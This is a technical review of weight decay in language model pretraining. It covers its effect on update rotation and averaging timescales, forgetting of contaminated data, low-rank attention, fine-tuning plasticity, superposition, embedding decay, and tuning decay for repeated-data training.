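With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, a typical weight settles at about 0.04. Dividing the size of one update by this length gives the average turn per step, in radians:

√(2sλ · (1 − β)/(1 + β))

With the usual momentum coefficient β of 0.9, the turn is about 0.0018 radians, or a tenth of a degree. At equilibrium, the turn depends on the learning rate and the decay only through their product. But the squared length approaches equilibrium over about 1/(2sλ) steps, or 17,000 here, so a short run may end before reaching it.

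AdamW makes neurons' weight vectors rotate at similar rates, whereas under Adam with an L2 penalty the rate depends on the size of each neuron's gradients. Kosson and colleagues found that this balance contributed to AdamW's advantage. They also built optimisers that set the rotation rate directly, which provided the benefits of weight decay and needed less warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate rises from a low value).

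Real gradients contain more signal than this calculation assumes. According to *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026), the learning signal accounted for 88–94% of the upward push on weight size early in Pythia-70M's training, and noise contributed very little. The weights still followed a target proportional to √(s/λ), which moved as the learning rate changed, but they overshot it before decay pulled them back.

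The equilibrium also affects how well settings tuned on a small model work on a wider one. μP, a popular method for transferring them, lowers the learning rate in proportion to width. If the decay stays the same, the wider model's weights eventually turn more slowly. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that the best base learning rate transferred well between LLaMA models only when they raised the decay enough to keep sλ constant. They also found that the assumptions behind μP's scaling held only briefly at the start of training.

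### Controlling step size directly

If weight decay works by controlling the turning rate, a more direct control should be able to replace it. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* with Hyperball, which fixes the norm of each weight matrix and of each update. They combined it with Muon, an optimiser that gives all the singular values of a matrix's update about the same size. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would need 20–30% more training text to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. The advantage was smaller on a public speed benchmark, where Hyperball cut Adam's training from 5,625 steps to 4,875, but Muon took 3,325 steps with either Hyperball or well-tuned decay.

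In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) showed that weight decay can affect step size long after it ends. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a decay of 0.15 for only the first 44% of the run. When the decay stopped, the model's loss was 0.26 higher than in a run without decay. Its loss became the lower of the two only after 73% of training, and was 0.028 lower at the end. Its weights were then still only 60–66% as large as those in the run without decay, so the same updates changed their direction more.

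To test whether the larger turns caused the gain, the researchers held the weight norms fixed in a model with 162 million parameters and replayed the relative step sizes from earlier runs. Steps from a run with early decay lowered the final loss by 0.022–0.023 compared with steps from a run without decay, while the difference between the original runs was 0.017. Most of the gain in the replay came from steps taken after the decay had ended.

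Larger turns did not always help. A period of decay that began 60% of the way through training made the final loss worse, even though it shrank the weights by the same factor as a period at the start that improved the loss. The theory explains how early decay continues to affect training, but not why its timing matters. The result also differs from that on Ali's permutation task, where decay only in the first quarter of training brought no improvement.

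Constant decay did little for the larger Muon models. The best value tested lowered the loss by only 0.001 at 1.4 billion parameters and raised it by 0.001 at 3.4 billion, so constant decay does not always bring its usual benefit. Early decay helped at both sizes, but most of these results come from single runs. With AdamW, early decay helped at 162 million parameters but not at 405 million.

### The weights as a moving average

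Decay also determines how much each past update contributes to the current weights. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, showed this by rewriting AdamW's step. If uₜ is Adam's scaled update, then

wₜ = (1 − sλ)wₜ₋₁ − suₜ

A moving average with a timescale of τ steps follows the rule

new average = (1 − 1/τ) · old average + (1/τ) · new value

The two are identical if τ = 1/(sλ) and the new value is −uₜ/λ. AdamW's weights are therefore a moving average of past updates, scaled by −1/λ. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1,

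τ = 1/(0.0003 × 0.1) ≈ 33,000 steps

An update keeps about 37% of its original contribution after 33,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. If the learning rate then falls to 0.00003, old updates fade much more slowly, with a timescale of about 333,000 steps.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Power Lines* that this view is limited because each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. Early text can therefore influence the final model by changing later updates, even after its direct contribution has disappeared.

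### Forgetting early text

If old updates fade, a model should gradually forget individual passages. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues tested this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) by adding benchmark questions to the training text, which can inflate test scores. They first trained a 124-million-parameter model on about 2.5 billion tokens, then added the questions during the next 2.5 billion, repeating some 144 times. After roughly 12.5 billion further tokens of new text, the model did no better on these questions than on ones it had never seen.

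Forgetting was also fast in OLMo-7B. Inserting four benchmarks into its training data four times each raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 further steps, or 13% of the remaining training, 87% of this increase had disappeared.

Bordt and colleagues then varied the weight decay and found that stronger decay made the model forget sooner. At all four strengths, the model forgot faster than the direct contribution of the old updates shrank. It also forgot without any decay, because training on new text also changes the weights.

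Assuming that forgetting is always at least this fast, Bordt and colleagues estimated it for models too expensive to retrain. By their estimate, the direct contribution of the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training had fallen almost to zero by the end. The same was true of the first 10% for Llama 3 405B, if its developers used a weight decay of 0.1. The models could still have kept some of what they learned in those periods, since later text repeats much of the same information. The experiments covered only benchmark questions, and the researchers warn that random strings or private details may behave differently.

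Questions spread evenly through training inflated scores more than those concentrated near the end, which does not fit a simple average of recent updates. Spaced repetition seems to help models remember, and a formula based only on the age of each update does not account for this.

### Choosing the decay for a larger run

Wang and Aitchison proposed that the best averaging timescale is a roughly constant number of epochs. Doubling the dataset then doubles the number of steps to average over, so the weight decay should halve if the learning rate and batch size stay the same. They found this pattern in a 124-million-parameter language model trained on a quarter, half and all of OpenWebText. But those runs went through the text about four times, so they did not test single-pass training.

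Bergsma and colleagues did test it, with models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. They expressed the timescale as a fraction of the whole run:

τ = B/(sλD)

where B is the batch size and D the amount of training text, both in tokens. The best fraction fell as the amount of text per parameter rose, approximately as

τ ≈ (D/N)⁻⁰·⁵

where N is the number of parameters. This gives about 22% of the run at 20 tokens per parameter and 7% at 200. The best decay is then B/(sDτ). Doubling the batch size doubles it, while doubling the training text for the same model lowers it by about 29%, instead of the 50% that Wang and Aitchison's rule implies. The formula also worked for runs that needed up to 1,000 times as much computation as the smallest ones used to fit it.

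Tuning weight decay gave modest gains. In a 610-million-parameter model, it lowered the loss from 2.595 to 2.579 at the smallest batch size and from 2.923 to 2.891 at the largest. At an intermediate batch size, the usual value of 0.1 was the best. Tuning decay worked better than tuning the learning rate at six of eight batch sizes.

Work from 2026 supports parts of these rules but does not settle the exponents. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), decay is also proportional to batch size, but falls by about 36% for each doubling of training text. The developers fixed both exponents before fitting the rest of their formula, so their results do not independently test either. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compares 216 ways of scaling learning rates, decay and other settings in language models, and reports that the best one changes with the target batch size, so a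 rule that works for one change in batch size may fail for another.

Constant decay may also be the wrong choice. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that, with two optimisers, weakening the decay during training consistently beat keeping it constant. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) multiplied the decay by the ratio of the current learning rate to its peak, so that the weights shrink by s²λ/s_max at each step. A 932-million-parameter model trained with Muon on this schedule reached the standard run's best loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. The schedule also stopped the steady fall in weight size seen under constant decay. However, Apte used a decay coefficient of 0.1 in both runs, so a weaker constant decay might have narrowed the gap.

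### A limit on every weight

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, give a different account, in which decay does restrict the final solution. They proved that if AdamW converges, it does so at a point that satisfies the standard optimality conditions for this problem:

minimise L(w), with every |wⱼ| ≤ 1/λ

The proof requires gradients computed on the whole dataset and a learning rate that never rises and whose sum over all steps is infinite. It also requires squared gradients to be averaged over at least as long a period as the gradients themselves.

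The limit arises because Adam's scaled update has an average size of at most 1 over a long run. If the weights stop moving, that average must cancel the decay, so λ|wⱼ| cannot exceed 1. For any weight below the limit, the gradient must be zero, since a steady non-zero gradient would produce an update of size 1.

This differs from an L2 penalty, which shifts every weight. Suppose the loss for one weight is ½(w − 3)². With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, the solution is 2.73, but AdamW with a decay of 0.1 can converge to exactly 3 because 3 is within the limit of 10. If the minimum were at 12, AdamW would stop at 10.

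Xie and Li tested the predicted limit on the largest weight in a small two-layer transformer, trained on all of Penn Treebank at every step. For weight decays of 1 and 2, the predicted limits were 1 and 0.5. The largest weight stayed near or below these limits with three settings of Adam's averages, but exceeded them with the default setting, which violated a condition of the paper's finite-time bound.

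This limit is unlikely to matter much for AdamW at ordinary settings. With a decay of 0.1, the limit is 10, about 250 times the typical weight of 0.04 from the equilibrium calculation. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight that starts at zero would need about 3,500 full-size updates in the same direction to reach 1. Gradient noise makes the limit harder to reach, as Xie and Li acknowledge, because it increases the number by which Adam divides each gradient. If a gradient averages 1 but has a standard deviation of 10, the average update is only about 0.1, and decay balances that update when the weight reaches 1.

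For Muon, the corresponding limit applies to a weight matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input. This value can be large even when every individual weight is small. Apte proved that, under constant decay, it eventually stays within 1/λ, and notes that values above this can arise in transformers' feed-forward layers. However, Apte's training set-up multiplies Muon's updates by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension. For a matrix whose larger dimension is 1,024 and a decay of 0.1, this raises the limit from 10 to 64, so a singular value above 10 would not show that the limit affects training.

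## What weight decay changes inside a trained language model

Weight decay controls the size of training steps, but it also changes the finished model. Language models trained with stronger decay have simpler attention matrices and learn new tasks better during fine-tuning. Decay may also limit how many separate features a model stores, though the evidence comes mainly from small artificial networks.

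### Why decay simplifies attention

An attention head scores how relevant one position in the text is to another. It multiplies the signal x at one position by a query matrix W_Q and the signal y at the other by a key matrix W_K, then takes the dot product of the results:

score = (W_K y)ᵀ(W_Q x) = yᵀ(W_Kᵀ W_Q)x

The attention score depends on the key and query matrices only through their product, W_KᵀW_Q. Likewise, what the head copies depends on the product of a value matrix and a projection matrix. Weight decay shrinks the separate factors, which does not have the same effect as shrinking their product.

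Suppose that two weights must satisfy ab = 4. Leaving out its strength, the L2 penalty is ½(a² + b²):

| a | b | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 32.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

The penalty equals |ab| + ½(|a| − |b|)². For a given product w = ab, it is lowest when the factors are the same size, and its minimum is |w|. The penalty on a single weight w would instead be ½w².

This matters most for small values. The cost ½w² is almost flat near zero, so even a tiny benefit justifies keeping a small weight. The cost |w| has the same slope all the way to zero, so a small weight survives only if the data pull on it hard enough. If the loss is ½(w − s)², with s positive, a penalty of strength λ gives

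single weight: w = s/(1 + λ)

product: w = s − λ if s > λ, and 0 otherwise

For matrices, the singular values take the place of w. Splitting a singular value σ evenly between the two factors puts √σ in each and gives a penalty of ½(σ + σ) = σ. The lowest L2 penalty for a given product is therefore the sum of its singular values, known as the nuclear norm. Suppose the singular values would be 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 without weight decay, and λ is 0.4. In the simplest linear case, weight decay on the two factors shrinks the first three to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and the other two to zero, so the product's rank (the number of non-zero singular values) falls from five to three. With a single matrix, all five would remain non-zero, with values between 0.14 and 0.71.

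Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that this correspondence holds for any differentiable loss. Every local minimum of the loss with an L2 penalty on the factors is also a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, among matrices of the rank the factors can produce.

They also proved that the effect begins long before training ends. In the one-number case, let g be the slope of the loss with respect to ab. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

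d(a²)/dt = −2gab − 2λa²

d(b²)/dt = −2gab − 2λb²

The data affect the squares of both factors equally, so the difference between the squares shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). As the factors become balanced, the L2 penalty on them approaches the nuclear norm of their product. The proof for matrices assumes that the weights stay bounded.

AdamW scales the gradients of the two factors differently, so the data terms no longer cancel exactly. Kobayashi and colleagues show that if AdamW converged with small weights, the result would match that of an L2 penalty of strength about ελ, where ε is the tiny constant in Adam's step and λ is the weight decay. With their ε of 10⁻⁸ and a λ of 0.1, that strength is only 10⁻⁹, too weak to matter. Gradient noise prevents real training from converging this way, so only experiments can show how large the effect is.

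### Rank in trained models

Kobayashi and colleagues measured pseudo-rank, the smallest share of singular values that adds up to 95% of their sum. Pseudo-rank fell as they increased weight decay on the attention layers of small recall networks, image transformers and language models with 125 million parameters. Even the usual decay of 0.1 lowered it noticeably.

They also varied the decay separately on the attention and feed-forward layers of the language models. The table shows some of the test perplexities after training on 10 billion tokens.

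| Feed-forward decay | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Some weight decay on the attention layers helped, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.25 worsened perplexity by 0.03 to 0.12. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that too low a rank harms language modelling. However, the experiment varied decay rather than rank, and decay also changes step sizes, so rank may not be the cause.

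Weight matrices can have low-rank structure without a higher loss. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) applies a nuclear-norm penalty directly to each weight matrix. In LLaMA models with 124 million to 500 million parameters, this made the matrices easier to compress than ordinary weight decay did, at the same validation loss.

In Llama 2 7B, the L2 penalty on the attention factors almost equals the nuclear norm of their product, which is the balance the theory predicts. This is only weak evidence that decay lowered the rank. Even without decay, gradient descent with very small steps preserves the initial difference between the factors, so factors that start small would also look balanced once they had grown.

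Han and colleagues repeated the rank measurements in larger models. In OLMo-2 models with about 1 billion parameters, a decay of 1.0 roughly halved the pseudo-rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product close to full rank. At the default decay of 0.1, both products were nearly full rank, unlike in the smaller models. Up to a decay of 0.6, lower rank accompanied better performance both before and after fine-tuning. In Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product stayed stable up to a decay of 1.0, but at higher values both the rank and performance collapsed.

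The theorem does not directly explain the OLMo-2 results, because these models normalise their queries and keys, so shrinking the whole query matrix leaves the attention scores unchanged. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) points out that ordinary decay changes only the scale of such a matrix, and has no useful effect once the gradients vanish. During pretraining, however, the gradients do not vanish, and they could keep rebuilding the useful parts of the matrix while decay shrinks the rest, which would lower the rank.

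Even where decay lowers the rank, it is unclear how this affects generalisation. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that the theory linking decay to low-rank attention does not establish any explicit relation between rank and generalisation.

### Learning new tasks after pretraining

Han and colleagues mainly studied plasticity, which they measured by fine-tuning a model on a task and testing it on the same task. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on six sets of problems with written-out reasoning, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They also used five tests of language understanding and common sense, and one safety task.

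| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay for reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The weight decay that gave the best later performance was above the default of 0.1 in every case. The 4-billion-parameter model was tested only at 0, 0.1 and 1.0, and the OLMo-2 model trained on 20 tokens per parameter was not tested above 1.0, so the optimum for those two could be higher.

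The conflict between pretraining loss and performance after fine-tuning is clearest in the OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Their validation loss after pretraining was 2.609 at a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. After fine-tuning, the models trained with decays of 0.3 and 1.0 were noticeably better at the reasoning tasks than the 0.1 model, which had the lowest pretraining loss.

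Plasticity had drawbacks, however. In this model, average accuracy on general benchmarks before fine-tuning fell from 61% at a weight decay of 0.1 to 56% at 1.0, although Han and colleagues conclude that decay does not seem to affect this performance. More plastic models also sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning.

Because the pretraining runs differed only in their decay, these experiments show that decay caused the better fine-tuning results. Smaller weights allow larger relative steps, which might explain part of the benefit. To check whether the result depended on fine-tuning settings, Han and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on two mathematical datasets, varying the learning rate over a sixfold range and also varying the batch size and decay. Models pretrained with stronger decay still did better when each model used its best settings, so step size probably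 does not explain the whole effect.

To look for other explanations, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to identify the sentiment or topic of a text from a model's internal activations. The probes were generally more accurate at every layer in models pretrained with stronger weight decay, and models with higher probe accuracy tended to do better after fine-tuning. Stronger decay also narrowed the gap between training and validation loss.

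Weight decay lowered the attention rank and changed these other measurements at the same time, so the experiments cannot show which of these changes, if any, made the models more adaptable. A more direct test would change the attention rank while keeping probe accuracy and weight sizes as similar as possible.

### Safety fine-tuning

The safety task combined 20,000 general instructions with between 300 and 2,000 examples of safe responses. Han and colleagues then gave the fine-tuned models 100 harmful requests and used another model to score each response for harmfulness from 0 to 4. They report that stronger weight decay during pretraining improved results on the safety task, as it did on the other tasks.

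A setting chosen before any safety training can therefore affect how well that training works. Stronger decay may not make a model safer overall, because a model that learns safe responses more easily might also learn harmful ones more easily, or lose its safety training sooner in later fine-tuning. The experiments did not test either possibility.

### More features than dimensions

Weight decay may also affect how a model represents features, such as "this text is in French". A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more than m features by using directions that overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

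*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that even one dimension can hold two features if both are rare. For example, one feature could push the value along that dimension up and the other push it down. A network can then read either feature correctly when it appears alone, and makes errors only when both appear. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, both appear in about 0.5% of the inputs that contain at least one.

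Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used weight decay to control superposition in a small network. The network compresses n features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature has its own row in W, whose length is near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it doesn't. With 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, the network represented only the most frequent features under strong weight decay. As decay weakened, it represented more features, and eventually nearly all.

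A simplified calculation shows why rare features disappear first. The network uses W both to store and to recover a feature, so the feature comes back multiplied by r, the squared length of its row. In this set-up, if overlaps are ignored, a feature present with probability p adds (4/3)p(1 − r)² to the loss, and an L2 penalty adds (λ/2)r. The total is lowest at

r = 1 − 3λ/(16p)

or at zero if this is negative. With λ = 0.01, a feature present in one of every 100 examples keeps an r of 0.81, while one present in fewer than about one in 530 disappears. As in attention, a squared penalty on weights that the network multiplies together removes weak components completely. The experiments used AdamW's decay instead of an L2 penalty, so the formula is only a guide.

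For their main comparison, Liu and colleagues produced dense packing with a negative weight decay of −1, which pulls each row towards a length of 1. Doubling the number of dimensions then roughly halved the loss, unless feature frequencies were very uneven. The improvement depended much more on how common each feature was when packing was sparse.

The evidence from real language models is indirect. Liu and colleagues examined the output layers of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models, treating each token as a feature. The average squared overlap between token directions was roughly 1/m, as in their densely packed networks. But random directions also average 1/m, so this does not show that training arranged the token directions in any special way. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in proportion to m⁻⁰·⁹¹, close to the predicted m⁻¹.

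These models show dense packing without negative decay, which suggests that ordinary decay does not prevent it. Liu and colleagues expect decay to reduce superposition in language models, but they did not test this by training language models at different decay strengths.

Decay may also rearrange features instead of removing them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words that appeared in Wikipedia passages. Some words tend to appear together, so "December" can help a network recover "Christmas". Storing 10,000 words separately, with rows of length 1, requires a squared norm of about 10,000, while a network with 800 dimensions that relies only on shared patterns needs about 800. At 800 dimensions, related words formed clear clusters only with weight decay.

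With realistic data, weight decay can favour overlaps that carry useful information, but these overlaps help less when words appear in unusual combinations. Prieto and colleagues observed this arrangement in small compression networks, not in language models trained at different decay strengths.

### Leaving the embedding table out

Developers do not always apply decay to every weight. OLMo 2's developers exempted the embedding table, which holds a vector for each token, because they found this made training more stable. They still applied decay to the gains, the learned multipliers that set the size of each layer's output. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, found that this combination makes it harder to teach the model a new vocabulary later.

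Researchers replaced the embedding table in saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model with random vectors. They then trained new input and output tables for 300 steps, with the rest of the model frozen. After this retraining, the loss was 0.11 higher for the version from step 100,000 than for the one from step 40,000, and 0.22 higher for the version from step 300,000. The model therefore seemed to lose plasticity as its original training went on.

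Part of the difference came from the learning rate. The original table had grown 2.25-fold between steps 40,000 and 300,000, and the new tables matched its size, so the same learning rate gave smaller relative steps in the older version. Scaling the learning rate to the table lowered the older version's loss by 0.11. Dividing the younger version's learning rate by 2.25 raised its loss by a similar amount, 0.12.

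The other problem was that the model had come to depend on the statistics of its old embeddings. As the embedding table grew and the gains shrank, the share of the second layer's input that came directly from the embeddings rose from 18% at step 40,000 to 92% at step 100,000. Random vectors lacked the patterns that later layers had learned to use. When Nakatsuka and Kubo instead randomly reassigned the old vectors to different tokens and scaled the learning rate, older versions did better than the younger one by 0.08 to 0.12. When each version used its best learning rate, the older and younger versions did about equally well.

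To test whether selective decay caused these problems, the researchers trained small networks three times with each combination of decay on the table and the gains. The extra loss from random vectors is for tokens that had already appeared in the passage.

| Decay on | Direct share of embeddings | Extra loss from an unscaled learning rate | Extra loss from random vectors | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
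| Neither | 5% | 0.14 | −0.07 | 4.354 |
| Gains only, as in OLMo 2 | 77% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 4.302 |
| Table only | 1% | 0.01 | −0.11 | 4.393 |
| Both | 32% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 4.359 |

Applying weight decay to the embedding table almost eliminated the learning-rate problem and reduced the dependence on old embeddings, but raised the pretraining loss by 0.04 to 0.06. As in the experiments by Han and colleagues, the setting with the lowest pretraining loss was not the best for later learning.

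The evidence for this explanation from large models covers only two OLMo 2 training runs, and the tests used English text rather than a new language. When Nakatsuka and Kubo also trained the rest of the 1-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate, older versions fell behind even with reassigned old vectors, and selective decay did not explain why. For developers adding a new vocabulary to an existing model, they recommend scaling the learning rate to the size of the old table and drawing the new vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the old ones.

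## Training repeatedly on the same text

Single-pass training needs a constant supply of new text, which may run short. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. Developers can use the extra power to train for several epochs on the same text, but overfitting then returns, and the best weight decay can be more than 30 times the usual 0.1.

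### How much a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text for models trained without weight decay or dropout. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one, but tokens in later epochs were worth less. On a fixed set of 1 billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss on unseen text after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters did so after about 4. For web text, the best number of epochs stayed near four when the amount of text grew in proportion to model size.

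Compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, the extra loss grew almost in proportion to

(R − 1) · N/U

where R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. The spacing of repeats also mattered. Repeating each block of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. This unit divides the total cross-entropy by the length of the text in bytes, so it does not depend on how the text is split into tokens.

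### Thirty times the usual decay

Kim and colleagues trained models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens. With a decay of 0.1, too many epochs raised the validation loss of a 300-million-parameter model, although its training loss kept falling. Larger models did not solve the problem. Even with the best learning rate and number of epochs for each size, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one. Tuning the decay as well gave these settings:

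| Parameters | Epochs | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |

Loss now fell steadily with model size. Extrapolating the trend to an infinitely large model gives a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model with ordinary decay. Loss did not fall steadily when models of every size used the smallest model's decay of 0.8.

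In a comparison of the best 300-million-parameter runs at weight decays of 0.1 and 1.6, the run with stronger decay had higher training and validation loss for most of training. Its losses fell much more slowly at first, then dropped quickly near the end and finished lower. The two runs also differed in learning rate and length, but raising only the decay produced the same pattern. Loss curves cross in a similar way in single-pass training, so the crossing alone does not show that decay prevented overfitting.

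Kim and colleagues estimated how much text the ordinary recipe would need to reach the same losses. It would need 2.09 times as much to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model with tuned decay, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble that averages the logits of five such models. When they extrapolated to an ensemble with no limit on the number or size of its models, the estimate rose to 5.17 times.

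The best weight decay for a model in an ensemble was usually half the best value for a model used alone, with twice as many epochs. Each member then overfits more, which Kim and colleagues suggest may help the members learn different features of the data. When they trained a new model on a mixture of real text and text generated by an ensemble, the best weight decay was only 0.1, even with 16 passes over the real text. Stronger decay also didn't help when they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text.

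### The price of strong decay

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, separated the benefit of decay from its cost. In the simplest version of their law, the loss is

E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P · (R − 1) · N/U

The first three terms give the loss if every token were new, and the last gives the cost of repetition. The researchers fitted the constants separately at four decay strengths, keeping the learning rate at 0.0002. For a 250-million-parameter model trained for 16 epochs on 100 million tokens, the fitted laws give the following losses, rounded separately:

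| Weight decay | P | Loss if all tokens were new | Cost of repetition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 3.07 | 0.86 | 3.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 3.08 | 0.48 | 3.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 3.16 | 0.27 | 3.42 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 3.63 | 0.03 | 3.66 |

A weight decay of 1.0 removes about 70% of the extra loss caused by repetition. A decay of 3.0 removes nearly all of it, but the model fits the text so much worse that the total loss rises. The best decay therefore depends on how scarce the text is and how much computing power is available. Under a more flexible version of the law, a decay of 1.0 becomes the best of the four values at about 10¹⁸ operations with 100 million distinct tokens, but not until 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations with 400 million.

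Lovelace and colleagues then used the law to choose model sizes and numbers of epochs, and trained the resulting models. For 250 million tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, the law gave 3 billion parameters and two epochs at a weight decay of 0.1, and 1 billion parameters and six epochs at a weight decay of 1.0. The second model reached a perplexity of 20.3, against 23.1 for the first. The two decay strengths gave similar results near the budgets where the law predicted equal performance.

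### Small batches and decay on embeddings

Other changes to training can partly replace strong weight decay. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (October 2026) trained models on 1 billion distinct tokens and retuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. Batches of about 64 sequences worked best at all three model sizes. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 20. Min attributes this to the noisier updates from small batches, which probably act as a regulariser.

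With batches of 64 sequences, a decay of 0.3 was best after one epoch and remained best until the loss stopped improving. Tuning the decay mattered more with large batches or less text. Kim and colleagues needed much more decay at the same batch size, but they had only a fifth as much text and repeated it in the same order every epoch, while Min reshuffled it.

Min also packed documents into new sequences each epoch and tested decay on the embedding table. With batches of 64, embedding decay lowered the loss from 2.971 to 2.951. Sharing one table between input and output made no difference by itself, but combining sharing with decay lowered the loss to 2.946 and moved the best stopping point from 24 epochs to 32. In Nakatsuka and Kubo's small networks, embedding decay had raised the pretraining loss. Whether to exempt embeddings from decay may therefore depend on how often the text repeats.

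### Do larger models need more decay?

Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay rose fourfold between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The law from Lovelace and colleagues is consistent with this finding, because the harm from repetition grows with model size. If the model in the table above had 25 million parameters instead of 250 million, a decay of 0.1 would beat 1.0 by about 0.10.

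Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, report the opposite trend. They tuned decay for models with 30 million and 370 million parameters and found that more repetition required much higher decay, especially in the smaller model, which needed up to 1.6, the highest value they tested.

The disagreement may come from what each study held constant. Kim and colleagues trained models of every size on the same text, whereas Qin and colleagues kept the number of tokens per parameter the same, so their larger model had about 12 times as much text. More text lowers the best weight decay. When Kim and colleagues increased text and model size together, the best weight decay stayed near 0.8.

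The averaging view may explain the result in small models. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, one epoch at 20 tokens per parameter took about 290 steps for the smaller model and 3,500 for the larger. If the best averaging window is a fixed number of epochs, as Wang and Aitchison proposed, the smaller model needs about 12 times as much weight decay as the larger one at the same learning rate.

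Decay values from different studies are also hard to compare directly, because the amount the weights shrink at each step depends on the learning rate too. In the experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, a decay of 1.0 shrank the weights by at most 0.02% per step. Kim and colleagues used a learning rate 15 times as high, so a decay of 1.6 shrank the weights by up to 0.48% per step. To settle the question of size, researchers would have to tune both the decay and the learning rate for several model sizes on the same text, with the same batch size and number of epochs.

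### Splitting the text differently each time

A repeated passage can be split into different tokens each time the model trains on it. A tokeniser builds tokens by merging neighbouring characters and fragments in a fixed order. Chai and Xiong used a method called BPE-dropout to skip each merge with a probability of 5%. The word "lower" might then be split into "low" and "er" in one epoch and into "l", "ow" and "er" in the next.

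The experiment used 60 models of 45 million parameters, each trained on about 100 million tokens of web text for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. Some models trained only on ordinary tokens, some trained only on random splits, and the rest switched from random to ordinary splits for the last 20% or 50% of training. Every test used ordinary tokens.

Randomly splitting tokens throughout training raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte after one epoch and 0.010 after four, but lowered it by 0.022 after eight and 0.154 after sixteen. The method reduced the damage from heavy repetition but did not make the extra epochs worthwhile, because the loss after sixteen epochs with random splits was still 0.064 higher than after four with ordinary tokens.

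In runs of up to four epochs, turning off random splitting for the last 20% of training lowered the loss by about 0.015, probably because the model could adapt to the tokens used in the test. In sixteen-epoch runs, the same change raised the loss by 0.038 compared with random splitting throughout. Turning it off for the last half, which meant eight passes over identical tokens, raised the loss by 0.093. After that switch, the loss fell from 1.232 to 1.225, then climbed to 1.364.

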